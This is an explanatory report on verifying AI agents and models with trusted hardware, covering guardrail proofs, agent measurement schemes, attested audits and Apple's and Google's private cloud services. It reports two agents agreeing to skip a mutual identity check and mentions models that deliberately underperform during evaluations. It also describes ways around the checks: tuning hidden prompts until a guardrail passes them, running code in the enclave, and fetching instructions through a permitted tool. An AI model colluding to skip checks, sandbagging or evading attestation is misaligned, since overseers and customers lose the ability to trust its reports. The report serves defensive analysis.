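
The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. The difference is mostly because all of the guardrail's software has to fit in the enclave's memory. For an agent that runs all month, the bill rises from about $8 to $140, not counting model calls. That increase might matter to someone who runs a free bot, but a company that negotiates purchases would hardly notice it.

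### What the signature leaves out

GPT-5.1 ran on OpenAI's servers, not in the enclave. The measured code determines which service the agent calls, and it can check the service's certificate to make sure nobody has redirected the request. The attestation therefore shows where the request went, but not which weights produced the answer.

The same is true of the guardrail's own model. The team ran Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, the reselling platform from the section on output tests. Saying that the guardrail ran therefore means only that the enclave sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the verdict it returned. If a provider there had served a smaller model, the attestation would have looked the same. Running Llama Guard inside the enclave would solve this problem, but its eight billion weights need about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision.

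Even the genuine guardrails made many mistakes. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that were bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the guardrail flagged.

| Guardrail | What it should flag | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 59% | 54% |
| Loki | Non-factual answers | 71% | 81% |

Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe content, and an unsafe response that it misses carries the same valid proof as a harmless one. Loki was better at finding errors, but it recognised only 61% of the factual answers as factual.

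A dishonest developer can also make the guardrail fail. Because the guardrail's code is public, ALICE could test hidden prompts on its own copy until the exaggerated forecasts passed the fact checker. Every answer would then come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety, and suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

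The private part could also bypass the guardrail by running code. The program that requests signatures accepts any text sent from inside the enclave, so an agent that could run its own commands there might submit text that no guardrail had seen. Jin's *ClawGuard*, the company's announcement of the software, says that the proof assumes "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave" and lists stronger restrictions as future work. The paper proposes letting the developer add only prompts, not executable code. That seems sensible, but it rules out many private tools that developers would want to add.

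### Why an agent is harder to measure than a server

A model server typically loads the same files each time it starts and doesn't change them afterward, but an agent keeps changing after launch. These changes complicate every scheme that compares a measurement with a reference value.

An agent's prompt often differs between tasks. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, which presents Bodea and colleagues' Omega system, includes a sample program whose prompt is a template. The agent fills it with the user's request and the tools and other agents currently available. A hash of the finished prompt would be different for every task, so nobody could publish an expected value in advance. A hash of the template stays the same but doesn't cover the inserted text.

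Memory changes too, and it influences what the agent does next. An operator could restore last week's copy to erase the agent's record of a promise. The old copy would still have a valid signature, so Omega also numbers each entry with a counter that the operator can't turn back.

Agents also run code that didn't exist at launch. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the US research nonprofit MITRE and two companies. It warns that file measurements may miss scripts that a program loads or writes while running. Many agents are written in Python, and the Python interpreter has the same hash whichever script it runs.

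Finally, an agent may delegate work to tools and sub-agents on other machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, places external tools and services outside the trusted boundary. If sub-agents run in their own TEEs, each needs a separate attestation and an authenticated connection to the agent that gave it the task.

One partial solution is to stop the agent from changing. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing an agent's tools at the start of a session and including them all in the first measurement, so that a customer could confirm the agent has these tools and no others. They call the idea speculative and point out that harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email could leak documents.

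The purchasing agent's own model shouldn't decide whether to carry out these checks. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were instructed to verify each other's identity. In one run, the agents agreed that one of them would skip the check. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore verify the report and block the negotiation if verification fails.

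### Hashing prompts and tools

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the simulated system by Nguyen and Husain mentioned earlier, checks an agent's setup against approved versions. They tested its checks of the model, a web-search tool and the system prompt by attacking agents built on five models, using five wordings of each attack and three repetitions.

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
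|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the search tool with a malicious one | 81% | 100% |
| Someone adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, the only protection was that a model sometimes refused a suspicious instruction. The substitute model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, performed the task it was given, so the swap always went unnoticed.

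The perfect scores are little evidence of how well the check would work against a dishonest operator. In the simulation, the check is an unsigned comparison inside the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain say that a signature would have added nothing, because no untrusted party produced the measurements. ATI also identifies the approved tool by its module and function name. If that is all it compares, it would miss a tool that someone had modified without renaming.

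The software Nguyen and Husain released for real use does add signatures. The supplier's certificate authority records the approved model, tools and prompt hash in the agent's identity token, and the agent sends a signed report of its current setup with every request. The customer's system compares the report with the token. But the report comes from the supplier's own host, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect a false report if that host is compromised. The attack results also come from the simulation, not from the released software.

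ATI can still catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying last month's prompt. In the simulation, its checks took about 174 microseconds per request in total, so operators have no reason to skip them to save time.

### Several agents in one virtual machine

Omega takes its measurements inside a confidential virtual machine, which roots them in hardware. Its Trusted Agent Platform puts many agents in one virtual machine, because starting a separate one for each agent would take about 18 seconds. The platform uses AMD's privilege levels to separate the agents from the software that manages and measures them.

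A single attestation then has to cover several agents and everything they depend on. Omega measures each part once and stores the result. For each new task, it measures only the new parts and combines those measurements with the stored ones in one report.

| What Omega attests | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Once |
| Model | 15.6 s | When first loaded |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When first loaded |
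| Input and output | About 0.2 s | Every task |

Attestation therefore takes almost 26 seconds for the first task and about a fifth of a second for each later task. Omega also treats application developers' prompts as untrusted until it has measured them.

Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that, if the final report passes, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware reports and the connection to the store of approved components are sound. It covers the design rather than the prototype, which is incomplete. The prototype lacks isolation between privilege levels, and the team tested it without the trusted start-up procedure that measures the platform's own software. The times above are real measurements, but nobody has yet shown that the whole system resists an attack.

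Omega also controls how agents use outside tools, which it can't run inside its own machine. A policy lists the permitted tools and limits their use, and the attestation report includes a hash of the policy. An attestation would confirm a faulty policy as readily as a correct one, though. For example, one sample policy is meant to stop an agent from buying two guitars when the user asked for one. It permits calls to "buy_item" but, as printed, counts calls to "but_item", so the limit would never apply. This is presumably a typo in the paper.

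*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach and runs the agent, the model and each outside application in separate virtual machines on the user's device. This suits components from companies that don't trust one another, because each company can check its own virtual machine before sending it any secrets. The design slowed the system by less than 5.15%, but this was measured on a prototype because no commercial hardware with the necessary Arm technology was available. As in the proof-of-guardrail system, the system prompt arrives only after attestation, so the attestation report doesn't cover it.

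### Checks while the agent runs

Spina and colleagues divide the evidence into three layers, including a platform layer for the hardware and firmware and an image layer for the software and configuration that the machine loads. The image layer includes hashes of system prompts, filter rules and safety policies. They recommend keeping these prompts, rules and policies in separate files, because a prompt written into the program's code is covered only by the hash of the whole container.

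The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards. By default, a monitor inside the TEE reports every 60 seconds on the state of the kernel, newly started programs and outgoing network connections. If an agent that normally contacts two services connects to a third, the monitor can raise an alert or withdraw the machine's approval. If the reports stop for two minutes, the approval lapses.

This helps with code that the agent writes for itself, because the monitor can observe the code's effects even if nobody has hashed it. However, an agent that sends a customer's prices through a permitted connection looks normal to the monitor. The framework is only a specification so far, and the draft gives no test results.

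Signed records of actions add detail about individual tasks. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that certifies a run only if it meets five conditions: each step had permission, the run followed an allowed path, refused actions had no effect, the history is intact, and someone can replay the run. Rhodes and Kang say the system doesn't replace TEEs.

Sokolov proposes combining signed records with hardware evidence by giving each action two verdicts, one on whether it was authorised and one on whether the platform passed its check. The most worrying case is an authorised action on a platform that fails its check, because the signed log alone would look normal.

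### One edited system prompt

Suppose the purchasing agent kept the supplier's manifest from their last deal. It lists four hashes, invented for this example. Since then, someone has added a line to the system prompt of the supplier's agent, telling it to quote automated buyers 5% more.

| Part | Hash in the old manifest | Hash today |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, including the safety filter | 8d20f6b1 | 8d20f6b1 |
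| System prompt | 3c97ae54 | e1047bd8 |
| Price-lookup tool | b65f1c09 | b65f1c09 |
| Model weights | 07e2d98a | 07e2d98a |

What the purchasing agent would detect depends on the scheme and who made the edit. An intruder might have changed only the prompt, while the supplier could also update every record it controls.

| Scheme | An intruder made the edit | The supplier made the edit |
|---|---|---|
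| Proof-of-guardrail | Not noticed, because the prompt is in the private part | Not noticed |
| ATI's released package | Noticed, as long as the host reports truthfully | Not noticed if the host keeps reporting the old hash |
| Omega, if complete | Noticed, because the agent's measurement changes | Noticed, because the purchasing agent has the old value |
| MITRE's framework | Noticed, if the prompt is in a measured file | Not noticed if the supplier has approved the new hash |
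| Sokolov's signed record | Not noticed, because his test measured only a stand-in for the model | Not noticed |

MITRE's framework does not detect the supplier's own edit because an application's operator sets the expected values for its own software, and outsiders receive only the verdict. If the verdict came with the prompt's hash, the purchasing agent could compare the hash with the old manifest.

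Omega does best here, but a supplier could get around it too, by leaving the measured prompt unchanged and having the agent fetch the pricing instruction through a permitted tool at the start of each deal. All four hashes would then match. Omega's log would record the tool call, but the purchasing agent would need to see the tool's reply to know that it contained an instruction.

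## Evaluations run inside attested hardware

If all the hashes match, the purchasing agent knows that the supplier is running the same model as last time, but not whether that model keeps other customers' prices confidential. Someone has to test the model to find that out. The supplier could send a test report, but the purchasing agent would have to trust that the score is real and that the tested model is the one now answering.

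Running a test inside a TEE can replace some of that trust. The hardware signs the score together with the model's hash. If a later attestation shows that a model with the same hash gave an answer, the customer can connect that answer to the score.

### An audit that keeps both sides' secrets

Testing another company's model creates a conflict. The owner doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the owner could train the model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect the auditor's side in particular. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a procedure that protects both:

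1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of a set of questions and a program that scores the answers.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of keys. It publishes an attestation of the image and the public key.
3. The model's owner checks the attestation and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test.
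4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs the hashes and the score. The enclave publishes the score and the attestation in a transparency log and shuts down.

Only the overall score leaves the enclave, so the auditor doesn't see the weights and the owner doesn't see the questions. (As printed, the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately, which would let someone put a different score next to a valid attestation. The text says that the attestation covers the score, so this is presumably an oversight.)

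Customers then use a second enclave, which downloads the test's attestation from the log and includes it in its own attestation. When the owner loads a model, this enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the tested model's. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score. If the answer is harmful, the customer can prove to a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

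### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU, so they ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on four CPU cores. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, XSum asks for short summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains users' messages to a chatbot, including some jailbreak attempts.

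| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU with the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needs a larger machine. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU.

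Small tests are still affordable. A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so generating 500 of them at these rates takes nearly three hours and costs about a dollar. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

### Laminator and PAL\*M

The idea of linking a hash to test results is slightly older. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, wanted to make model cards verifiable. They wrote small programs, called measurers, that run in an Intel SGX enclave and each attest one kind of property:

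- how an attribute such as sex is distributed in the training data
- that a model came from particular data and training settings
- a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set
- that a model gave a particular output for a particular input.

Each attestation identifies a model by its hash, so a customer can link attestations about the same model. For example, a bank's customer could confirm that the model that refused a loan is the one that passed a fairness test.

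Laminator ran only small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Measuring and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. They added between 40% and almost 4,000% to the time of a single prediction, because a hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model makes a prediction in less than one. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign every prediction. They measured a remaining overhead of 17% to 117%, although their table mislabels the ratios as percentages.

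Several of the same researchers extended the approach to language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, and added attestations for fine-tuning, quantization and whole chat sessions. For a test, the evidence consists of

$$h(\mathcal{M}),\quad h(\mathcal{M}_{tok}),\quad h_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{D}_{te}),\quad h(\text{metric}),\quad GPU_{att}$$

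These are the hashes of the model, its tokenizer, the test set and the score, plus the GPU's own report.

The test set's hash has its own symbol, $h_{\mathcal{D}}$, because large datasets often stay on a disk outside the protected memory, and the program reads records as it needs them. If the program hashed the whole file first, the machine's owner could alter a record before the program used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record while reading it. Training programs read records in random order, so the combined hash must not depend on the order. PAL\*M multiplies the records' hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

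In a toy version with the prime 97, multiplying record hashes of 12, 34 and 56 modulo 97 gives 53 in any order. If someone changes the second record and its hash becomes 35, the result is 46. Order does matter under the register rule from the first section. PAL\*M also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an owner can't swap two records unnoticed.

| | Laminator | Attestable Audits | PAL\*M |
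|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX, no GPU | Nitro Enclaves, no GPU | Intel TDX with an H100 |
| Largest model tested | Image classifier, 14.7 million parameters | Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits | Llama 3.1 8B, unquantized |
| Slowdown during a test | At most 0.35% | About 10% fewer tokens per second | MMLU took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7, or 8.8 instead of 7.8 with the test set on disk |
| Compared with | The same enclave without measuring | An ordinary server | The same confidential machine without measuring |

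The figures aren't directly comparable, because Laminator and PAL\*M leave out the overhead of the TEE. But PAL\*M shows that signing a test result adds little overhead when a model already runs on confidential hardware.

Attestation slows a single answer proportionally more than a long session. PAL\*M took 43 seconds instead of 15 to prove one answer from Llama, mostly because it hashed about 15 gigabytes of weights. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, since PAL\*M hashed the weights only once.

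### When the configuration changes

A test result applies to the configuration the auditor tested. For ToxicChat, Schnabl and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Please respond to the following user message." and a fixed sampling temperature. If the supplier runs the same weights with a prompt that instructs the model to reveal other customers' prices, the model's hash stays the same and the enclave attaches the same score to every answer. The enclave compares only the models, but the attestation also covers the prompt, so someone who could read both prompts would notice the difference.

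Even the weights tested may differ from those served, because the procedure lets an owner test a quantized copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from it. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's score as a valid approximation of the full model's. In support, they found that 4-bit and 8-bit copies gave 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500, and scored 56.2% and 57.5% on the MMLU questions they answered in a valid format. However, the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the copy in the enclave, partly because of a different context size. Similar results on three tests also don't show that the copies would behave alike on a fourth, such as one about keeping prices secret. PAL\*M shows that an 8-billion-parameter model wouldn't need the approximation on a confidential GPU.

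The evidence could also cover more of the configuration. Both PAL\*M and Laminator allow new measurers, and PAL\*M's session attestation includes the whole conversation so far. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. If a signed test result listed the same three items, a customer could see whether any of them had changed since the test.

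The supplier would then have to repeat the test after every edit. An automated exam like MMLU takes eight minutes, so even daily edits seem manageable. Proof-of-guardrail avoids the repetition because, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* points out, its developers can adopt an already tested guardrail without auditing the model again. But the customer then gets no score for the agent as a whole. None of the three systems has tested an agent with tools, and a change to a remote tool could invalidate the result without anyone noticing.

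### Weak tests and repeated runs

Duddu and colleagues say that attestation guarantees which computation ran, not that the computation is correct, so the signature on an easy test is as valid as the signature on a hard one. They propose that a trusted outside body certify the test set, and that the customer's software accept each kind of claim only from approved measurers. Schnabl and colleagues give the regulator a similar role. Customers therefore still depend on someone's judgement of the test, though that person need not work for the supplier.

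A good test can also miss rare failures. If the prompts are a random sample of what users send, twelve toxic answers in 500 are consistent with a true rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%. MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, warns that a good score on its safety benchmark means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations.

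An owner could also repeat a test and publish only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues tested the same 4-bit model on MMLU in three processor set-ups and got scores of 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, differences they attribute to random sampling. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss this problem for single answers and suggest that the customer either issue nonces that expire or demand proof of the whole session. For other operations they suggest a timestamp, which shows when a test ran but not how many runs came before it.

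If the test is public, the owner can repeat it without the auditor and report only the results they choose. A secret test makes this harder because the auditor has to send it to each new enclave and so knows how often it has run. Requiring every enclave to log its start as well as its result would expose abandoned runs.

### Keeping the questions secret

All three tests in the Attestable Audits prototype are public, so a model may have seen the questions during training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Keeping a test secret avoids this, but then customers can't inspect the questions. The signed hash helps a little, because the auditor can publish the questions once the test is retired, and anyone can then confirm that the enclave used them.

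*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had piloted a secret test on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts about harmful content. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated both trials.

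In the pilot's design, each side can hide parts of its code as well as its data. The hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides must approve the code before it runs.

The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the list. Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system builds, because that requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the test prompts, but AVERI had to trust Google for much of that assurance. The pilot's setup was probably still safer than Google's ordinary API, where the prompts would have arrived as readable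 text.

The pilot also didn't give customers a score they could check. AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves, so the hardware could at most attest to the answers, not the verdicts. Trask and colleagues report no scores and describe no step that publishes the model's hash for customers to compare with that of the model they use.

Larger models will need several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists safety evaluation results among the things a TEE might attest, but considers the technology unready for regulators, mainly because it works on only one GPU at a time. That limit no longer applies to newer chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did. If every new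 system prompt required another round of both, few suppliers would keep their test results up to date.

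## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and public logs of server software

Cohere records its approved releases in a public log, so a special version of the software for one customer would leave a trace. Apple has built its Private Cloud Compute service around such a log.

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers, when the device can't answer them itself. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the design, nobody but the user can see the data in a request, not even Apple's staff, and outside researchers can check this. Like Cohere's encrypted vault, PCC is mainly a privacy product.

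### What a node measures

Apple calls each server a node and originally built all of them around its own chips. The root of trust is the Secure Enclave, as on an iPhone. Before a node enters service, Apple takes high-resolution images of its parts, seals the case and inspects the machine again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that the Secure Enclave holds.

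When the node starts, the Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted programs that Apple has signed for that node. No other code can run, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. The node also stops programs from generating new machine code, so the attestation covers all the code on the node. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, which administrators would normally use to inspect a server.

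A request then goes roughly like this:

1. The user's device asks for nodes, and a load balancer returns a small group that are probably free.
2. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and confirms that the measurements match a release in the public log.
3. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each node that passed.
4. One of these nodes decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

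A node running unlogged software never gets a usable key, so it receives only ciphertext. Apple can't waive this rule from the server, because the device enforces it. But Apple also writes the device's operating system, much as Cohere writes the proxy that checks Cohere's servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that both use the published protocol, with some deviations in how they handle access tokens.

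### Keeping requests away from a chosen node

An attacker who had broken into one node would want the victim's requests to go there. PCC makes that difficult by removing whatever would identify the victim. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address from Apple, and the load balancer sees little more than it needs to find the right model. Since the device encrypts each request for only a few nodes, one compromised node can read only a small share of the traffic. If there were 1,000 nodes and each request went to ten of them at random, the share would be 1%. (Apple doesn't give these figures in its post.)

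Apple still needs to know that a request comes from a genuine device. It uses blind signatures, which let a server sign a number without seeing it. Suppose a device wants a signature on 2790, using the toy RSA keys from the first section. It picks a secret number, 2, raises it to the power 17 and multiplies the result by 2790. It then divides by 3233 and sends Apple the remainder, 3017. Apple's server knows which device is asking, signs 3017 and returns 130. The device divides 130 by 2 and gets 65, a valid signature on 2790. When 2790 and 65 later arrive with a request, Apple can verify the signature but can't tell which device it signed for.

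In PCC, the device first gets a long-lived token, then exchanges it through the relay for a batch of one-time tokens, which it uses for its requests. Dittmar and colleagues were able to use the same one-time token between two and five times. They also found that a value stored with each one-time token links it to the long-lived token, so anyone who held both tokens and the value could tell which requests came from the same long-lived token. Only the node that processes the request receives all three.

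More importantly for attestation, the team also found that Apple's live servers accepted long-lived tokens whose signature the team had overwritten with zeros, even though Apple's published source code checks that signature. The check seems to exist but not to be active. A setting may have turned it off, in which case someone could read the code of a correctly logged release and still be wrong about what the server does. After the team reported its findings, Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

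### A log with four entries

Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a hash tree, like the one Cohere uses for disk blocks. If a log were a plain list of releases, every phone would have to download all of it to check that nothing had changed. The log's operator signs only the tree's root and the number of entries.

An example log has four software releases with the hashes 12, 34, 56 and 78. The toy hash function from the section on Cohere joins two numbers, squares the result, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

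| Part of the tree | Numbers joined | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1234 | 50 |
| Second pair | 5678 | 85 |
| Root | 5085 | 32 |

**Proof that an entry is included.** A node reports that it runs the third release, which has the hash 56. The phone has the signed root, 32, and receives two more numbers, 78 and 50. It joins 56 with 78 to get 85, and 50 with 85 to get 32, so the release is in the log. For an unlogged build with the hash 57, the same two numbers lead to 18 and then 94, which doesn't match the root. A real hash function would make it impractical to find other numbers that lead from 57 to the right root. The proof also stays short as the log grows. For a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes.

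A researcher can check that the log still contains the first three releases after Apple adds a fourth. Before the addition, the tree had three entries, and its root was 47, the hash of 50 joined with 56. The researcher saved that root. The log now sends 50, 56 and 78. The researcher hashes 50 with 56 and gets the old root. Hashing 56 with 78 gives 85, and hashing 50 with 85 gives the new root, 32. Since 50 and 56 are used to compute both roots, the first three entries haven't changed.

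If the operator had tried to hide the second release by changing its hash from 34 to 35, the first pair would hash to 94 and the new root would be 53. The operator would have to put 50 in the proof to reproduce the old root and 94 in the same place to produce the new one, but a proof can hold only one value there.

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs, one for the victim and one for everyone else, because each log could be consistent on its own. Apple forbids operators of website certificate logs from showing conflicting versions to different parties. To catch a violation, people have to compare the roots they have received. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, describes programs that help by keeping a full copy of a log, fetching new entries frequently and checking that the copy matches the log's public commitments. Two different signed roots for the same number of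 entries would prove that the operator had cheated.

The contents page of Apple's security guide, as recorded by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists an on-device report containing the transparency data for that device's requests. A user who suspected a separate log could compare this report with the public log.

### What the log adds to attestation

Without the log, a phone might accept any software Apple had signed, including a build made for one victim. The log means Apple would first have to publish that build's measurement where anyone could see it, and couldn't remove the entry later without detection. This should deter Apple from making such a build if it expects people to check the log, and also gives it an argument against a government that demands a secret version.

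The log doesn't show that the software is safe. Apple could log a release that leaks every prompt, and phones would accept it. Researchers could find the leak by examining the release, but Apple has up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, unless the relevant updates come out sooner. Such a release could therefore run for almost three months while outsiders could see only its hash.

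Apple could also give every node a release with a hidden instruction to copy one person's prompts. The relay and the blind signatures make this harder, because the node doesn't receive the person's name or IP address separately from the request. But the request itself can still identify them, since an email, for example, often contains its author's name.

Forged attestations are harder to rule out. The security company Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple could in principle certify a key that never belonged to a node and use it to sign a report containing the measurements of a logged release. The victim's phone would accept the report, and the log would look normal.

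### What researchers can run

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that anyone who has a recent Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory can use. A researcher can list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the programs and start a release in a virtual machine. Apple adapts the start-up process and the kernel for the virtual machine, but the rest of the software runs as it does on a node. Apple also pays up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a node and up to $1 million for a remote attack that gives full control over the code a node runs.

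Apple publishes source code for only some components. Dittmar and colleagues complain that the builds aren't reproducible and that the published programs lack the labels that would make them easier to read. Researchers can confirm that a program matches the log, but they have to work out much of what it does from machine code. The virtual machine comes with demonstration models, so a researcher can test how the software handles a prompt but learns little about the model that would answer it in production.

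### Gemini technology on Google's servers

Both the models and the hardware changed in 2026. In January, Google and Apple announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple's server chips were poorly suited to models of that size because Apple had designed them for consumer devices, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026), summarising reporting by The Information.

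In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. *Apple says its AI is still private* reports that AFM 3 Cloud, a general model, and ADM 3 Cloud, which generates images, stay on Apple's own servers, while AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and agents that use tools, runs on NVIDIA hardware that Google owns. The GPUs are from the Blackwell generation, according to NVIDIA, and work alongside Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

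Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software that it has approved. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored one. For components that could leak user data if someone compromised them, the attestation also has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. (In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), an engineer put it more broadly and said the rule applies to every piece of hardware.)

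The new arrangement may be safer than the old one in one respect, because a single company can't forge both attestations, whereas on Apple's own nodes security depends entirely on Apple. But two signatures wouldn't help against a hidden channel in the chip that processes the data. Apple also said the Google servers would get their full protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users may have had less protection than the announcement describes.

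### Google's own version

Google runs a similar service for its own devices. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes requests passing through confidential virtual machines on AMD processors to Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. As with PCC, outside companies run relays that hide the user's IP address, and anonymous tokens replace the user's identity.

The main difference is that an Apple device checks the servers itself, while a phone using Google's system relies on Google to check them. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) is a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group, which Google hired. The phone has a built-in public key, and an internal Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts data only for a server authorised by Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network.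 Borg Prime is supposed to check a server's attestation before authorising it.

| | PCC on Apple's chips | PCC on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the chips | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD and Google |
| What the company publishes | Measurements and programs for every release, and some source code | All programs, as announced in June 2026 | Hashes of the application programs, and a summary of the outside review |
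| Who checks the server's software | The user's device, against the public log | The user's device, which accepts only software that Apple has approved | Google's authorisation system, against internal reference values |
| What outsiders can examine | Node software in a virtual machine | Research tools and live nodes in a research mode, as announced | Whatever Google shows its auditors; wider access was planned in November 2025 |

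NCC Group's ten consultants spent 100 working days on the review. They didn't examine the AMD platform or the phone apps, and for some checks they had to rely on Google's statements or its internal tools. For example, to confirm that a crash wouldn't save users' data to a file, they watched by screen share while Google's staff crashed the programs.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data. For example, Borg Prime could authorise a modified server that sent copies elsewhere. They think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden channel. That seems right for the chips, but a company can still give up control over who checks the software. Google has begun to do this by publishing hashes, and would go further by letting outside experts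 inspect the attestation evidence, as it plans to.

### Which model answered

An Apple user may not know whether an answer came from the cloud. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device selects where to process a request without notifying the user. On macOS 15.4, it proofread and rewrote text locally but sent text to PCC to be summarized. Since June 2026, there have also been several cloud models on two kinds of hardware.

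A request that goes to PCC includes the name of a model, such as "instruct_server_v1.base" in the team's requests. The log shows that the server ran approved software, which presumably loads the named model. But the name is a label Apple chose and doesn't identify the weights.

Apple commits to logging the measurements of "all code", but weights are data, and the 2024 post doesn't say whether each model's hash appears in the public log. The post does say that models get the same integrity protection as code, so a node should detect altered weights. The contents page of the security guide mentions settings and downloaded assets that can change how a node behaves without a restart. If models are among those assets, Apple could replace one without changing the logged serving software. Google's ledger has a similar gap, since Google describes its entries as hashes of application programs.

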